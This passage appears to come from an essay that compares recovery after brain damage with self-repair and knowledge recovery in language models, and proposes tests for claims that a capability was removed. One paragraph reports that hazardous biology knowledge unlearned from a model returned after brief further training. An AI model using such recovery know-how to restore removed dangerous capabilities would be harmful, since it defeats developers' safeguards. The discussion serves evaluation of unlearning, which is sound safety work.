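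Whitacre and Bender tested this with simulated proteins that could each do up to two jobs. In the redundant version, the proteins came in identical groups. In the degenerate version, any two proteins shared at most one job. Both versions had the same total number of abilities. In an earlier paper, they found that the degenerate system could survive about 660 combinations of gene deletions, compared with about 280 for the redundant one. In a later paper, they let only proteins that shared a job with the lost ones respond, and the advantage disappeared. Roughly half of the degenerate system's robustness had come from proteins that shared no job with the lost ones but were linked to them through other proteins.

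An experimenter who removed a part and its obvious replacement would miss this kind of compensation. Whitacre makes the related complaint that biologists often delete one gene and look for mechanisms that stabilise one trait.

The backup heads show that overlapping functions also arise in language models. Long chains of compensation are still a conjecture for models. In Whitacre and Bender's simulation, proteins tend by design to take on any unfilled job they can do. Self-repair is only a limited equivalent in a model with fixed weights. Retraining is a closer match because it changes whichever weights can reduce the remaining errors.

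Another difference is that animals evolved under the threat of injury, and their brains have to keep working while they grow and age, whereas developers seldom train language models to cope with damage. This would seriously weaken the comparison if overlap arose only as a protection. But Whitacre and Bender think that living things probably acquire much of their degeneracy passively, and the model that McGrath and colleagues studied repaired itself although it was trained without dropout. Overlap is also possible in planned systems. *Evolutionary Mechanics* (2011) simulated the planning of vehicle fleets for an uncertain future and found that degeneracy could be an advantage there.

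Researchers disagree about how far a model's capabilities can be separated. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, an online post, argues that unlearning researchers tacitly assume capabilities are separable, so that developers could remove one with much less work than retraining. *AI Engram* (2026) is more hopeful and describes units of memory that researchers can combine or erase with simple arithmetic. Such units would weaken the analogy with the brain if the erased knowledge did not return with further training.

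The mathematical sense of "degenerate" can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a network can be degenerate in this sense without having any backup. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses the word this way. For example, if a signal passes through two weights in turn, doubling one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged, but deleting either weight stops the signal.

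### Latent routes, savings and early damage

Self-repair is most like the unmasking of a latent route, because in both the substitute exists before the damage. The clearest examples are the macaques' premotor cortex and GPT-2's backup heads, and in each case a second intervention removed some or all of the recovered function. But the macaques took months to recover, probably because the weaker pathway had to become stronger, whereas the backup heads needed no change.

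Suddenly disabling a component can mislead researchers about its importance. Silencing Nif made it look more important than it was, because HVC temporarily stopped working normally, whereas ablating an attention head can make it look less important than it was, because other heads compensate immediately.

The return of unlearned knowledge is more like savings, the faster relearning of forgotten material, than recovery from a lesion. Most unlearning methods adjust the weights without deleting anything, so some researchers compare unlearning with ordinary forgetting. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likens its method to experiments in which people who repeatedly suppress a memory when they see a cue later find it harder to recall. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) uses the idea of long-term memory to explain why unlearned concepts can come back. These comparisons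 fit the evidence better than a lesion does, because a person may be unable to recall a memory that the brain still holds.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* explains how this gap between behaviour and memory can arise. Training on a narrower set of texts pushes the model steadily away from the missing behaviour, so the change grows in proportion to the number of steps. The internal representations behind that behaviour wear away through random noise in the updates, and the effects of noise add up only as the square root of the number of steps. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, then

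steps to suppress the behaviour ∝ 1/η

steps to erode the representations ∝ 1/η²

With a learning rate ten times smaller, suppression takes ten times as many steps and erosion takes a hundred times as many. A smaller learning rate therefore leaves a longer period in which the model appears to have forgotten but has not. The formulas come from small networks trained on an artificial grammar, but a model trained on English and French behaved similarly. When the researchers continued training it on English alone, it stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps. At that stage, some French text restored its French immediately, but after much more English training it relearned French far less readily.

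Filtering training data is only roughly comparable to brain damage around birth, because a baby who has a stroke loses tissue but still hears people talk every day, whereas a filtered model has all its weights but is never trained on the missing material. A child with a healthy brain who has never heard Korean would be a closer match. In both cases, the ability depends on whether someone teaches it.

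### Lesioned models and aphasia

Researchers have also compared damaged language models with damaged brains. Lo and colleagues call the recovery of their pruned models "neuroplasticity", and *Bridging Brains and Models* treats retraining a model's undamaged parts as a form of rehabilitation.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for attention heads whose removal would make a model write like someone with aphasia. A classifier trained mostly on patients' speech scored the model's attempts to tell the story of Cinderella or describe making a sandwich. The search removed heads until the classifier gave the chosen type of aphasia a probability above one half, then restored any that did not need to be removed. It succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia. The paper calls models "functionally analogous" to brains in this respect,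 but does not claim that their components correspond to particular brain areas. Because the search selects for aphasia-like text, it can show that a model can produce such text, but not that damage usually has this effect.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set weights to zero throughout five models with about 1 billion weights each and compared the resulting symptoms with 6,000 samples of human speech, five sixths of them from people with aphasia. The models got stuck in repetitive loops in 43 per cent of their answers, compared with 11 per cent of the human samples, but their meaning was unclear in only 14 per cent, compared with 45 per cent of the human samples. In a smaller set checked by specialists, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues conclude that their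 results do not justify equating parts of a model with areas of the brain.

This is convincing evidence against treating a lesioned model as a patient, but it does little to weaken the argument for caution, which requires only that functions survive local damage, whatever symptoms appear when those functions fail. Roll and colleagues found an example in a model with 7 billion weights. Ablating a single layer produced no symptoms they could detect, but damaging several layers together did.

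### Fixed weights and direct evidence

A deployed model's weights stay the same until someone changes them, so a capability that is truly out of its reach will not return with time. A brain keeps adjusting after damage, so the brain cases overstate the risk that a capability removed from a model will return by itself. However, a model with fixed weights can still compensate for damage within a computation, use information in its prompt, or reveal knowledge that earlier questions failed to draw out.

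The danger also depends on who controls the weights. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) used several methods to unlearn hazardous biology in a model with 7 billion weights, then trained the resulting models further. After 200 steps, nearly all of the lost performance on the biology test had returned. But the researchers could save the change in weights that one of their methods had made and add it again after the further training. This lowered the biology score even in models that they had trained directly on the forgotten material. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers could do the same each time it updates a model or a customer fine-tunes one, but not for a model that people have already downloaded.

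A further objection, which is largely right, is that experiments on models make the analogy unnecessary. Deeb and Roger recovered facts from models that had apparently lost them. Lee and colleagues made a model behave as if it had never learned Korean and still found traces of the language. Either result is better evidence about AI than any number of stroke patients. The brain cases are more useful as a guide to method. Before there were language models to edit, neuroscientists had learned from these cases to damage a second area, to test more than once and to watch how a subject performs a task.

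### Checks for a claim of removal

Joint ablation, the equivalent of a double lesion, can show that components were compensating for one another, so that removing one was not enough. It cannot rule out that other components would take over, because there are too many combinations to test. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about nine quadrillion different sets of 11, the number of name movers and backups combined.

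Biologists have the same difficulty. *The highly buffered Arabidopsis immune signaling network*, a study of a small flowering plant, notes that closely related genes can compensate for one another, but so can unrelated parts of the network, which are harder to predict. A large ablation may also simply break the model. To control for this, *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends removing different proportions of the weights to see how the loss grows, and comparing lesions that do equal harm to the model's general command of language.

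Neuroscientists can test for later recovery by waiting, but a model's weights don't change on their own, so developers have to train it further. They could start with unrelated text, then move to neighbouring subjects and finally to some of the forgotten material, testing the model along the way. If the knowledge returns after training on unrelated text, it must have survived the removal, unless the training only repaired general damage. If it doesn't return, the model has withstood only that amount and kind of training, and someone with better data or more patience might still recover the knowledge.

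Testing a model on independent held-out items can show that it regained facts from its own weights rather than from the retraining. This doesn't rule out that the weights hold more, and it is of little use for general skills. Given what Yoon and colleagues found about sentence form, the retraining questions should come in several forms.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) supports Deeb and Roger's suspicion that recently added facts are easier to remove. In two models that handle both images and text, facts added by fine-tuning largely disappeared during the first pass of unlearning, while facts from the original training faded much more slowly. Developers should therefore test unlearning on the kind of facts they want to remove.

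A control model that was never trained on the removed capability shows how much a model would learn from retraining alone. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), the controls were image classifiers trained without one class of pictures. They got none of that class right at first, but averaged about 66 per cent after one relearning procedure. Classifiers that had unlearned the class by a method called SCRUB rose from about 1 to 24 per cent under the same procedure. Without the controls' much larger gain for comparison, that rise would look like the return of hidden knowledge.

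The control also has weaknesses. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that the result of unlearning depends on the order in which a model learned things. The researchers put a Llama model with 3 billion weights through six training sequences before unlearning. Unlearning suppressed only the targeted wording in four of the resulting models, but also suppressed paraphrases in the other two. A single control may therefore be a poor standard for a model with a different training history, and several would be better. Even one control for a large model is so expensive that most developers could afford this check only on smaller models, where unlearning may not work in the same way.
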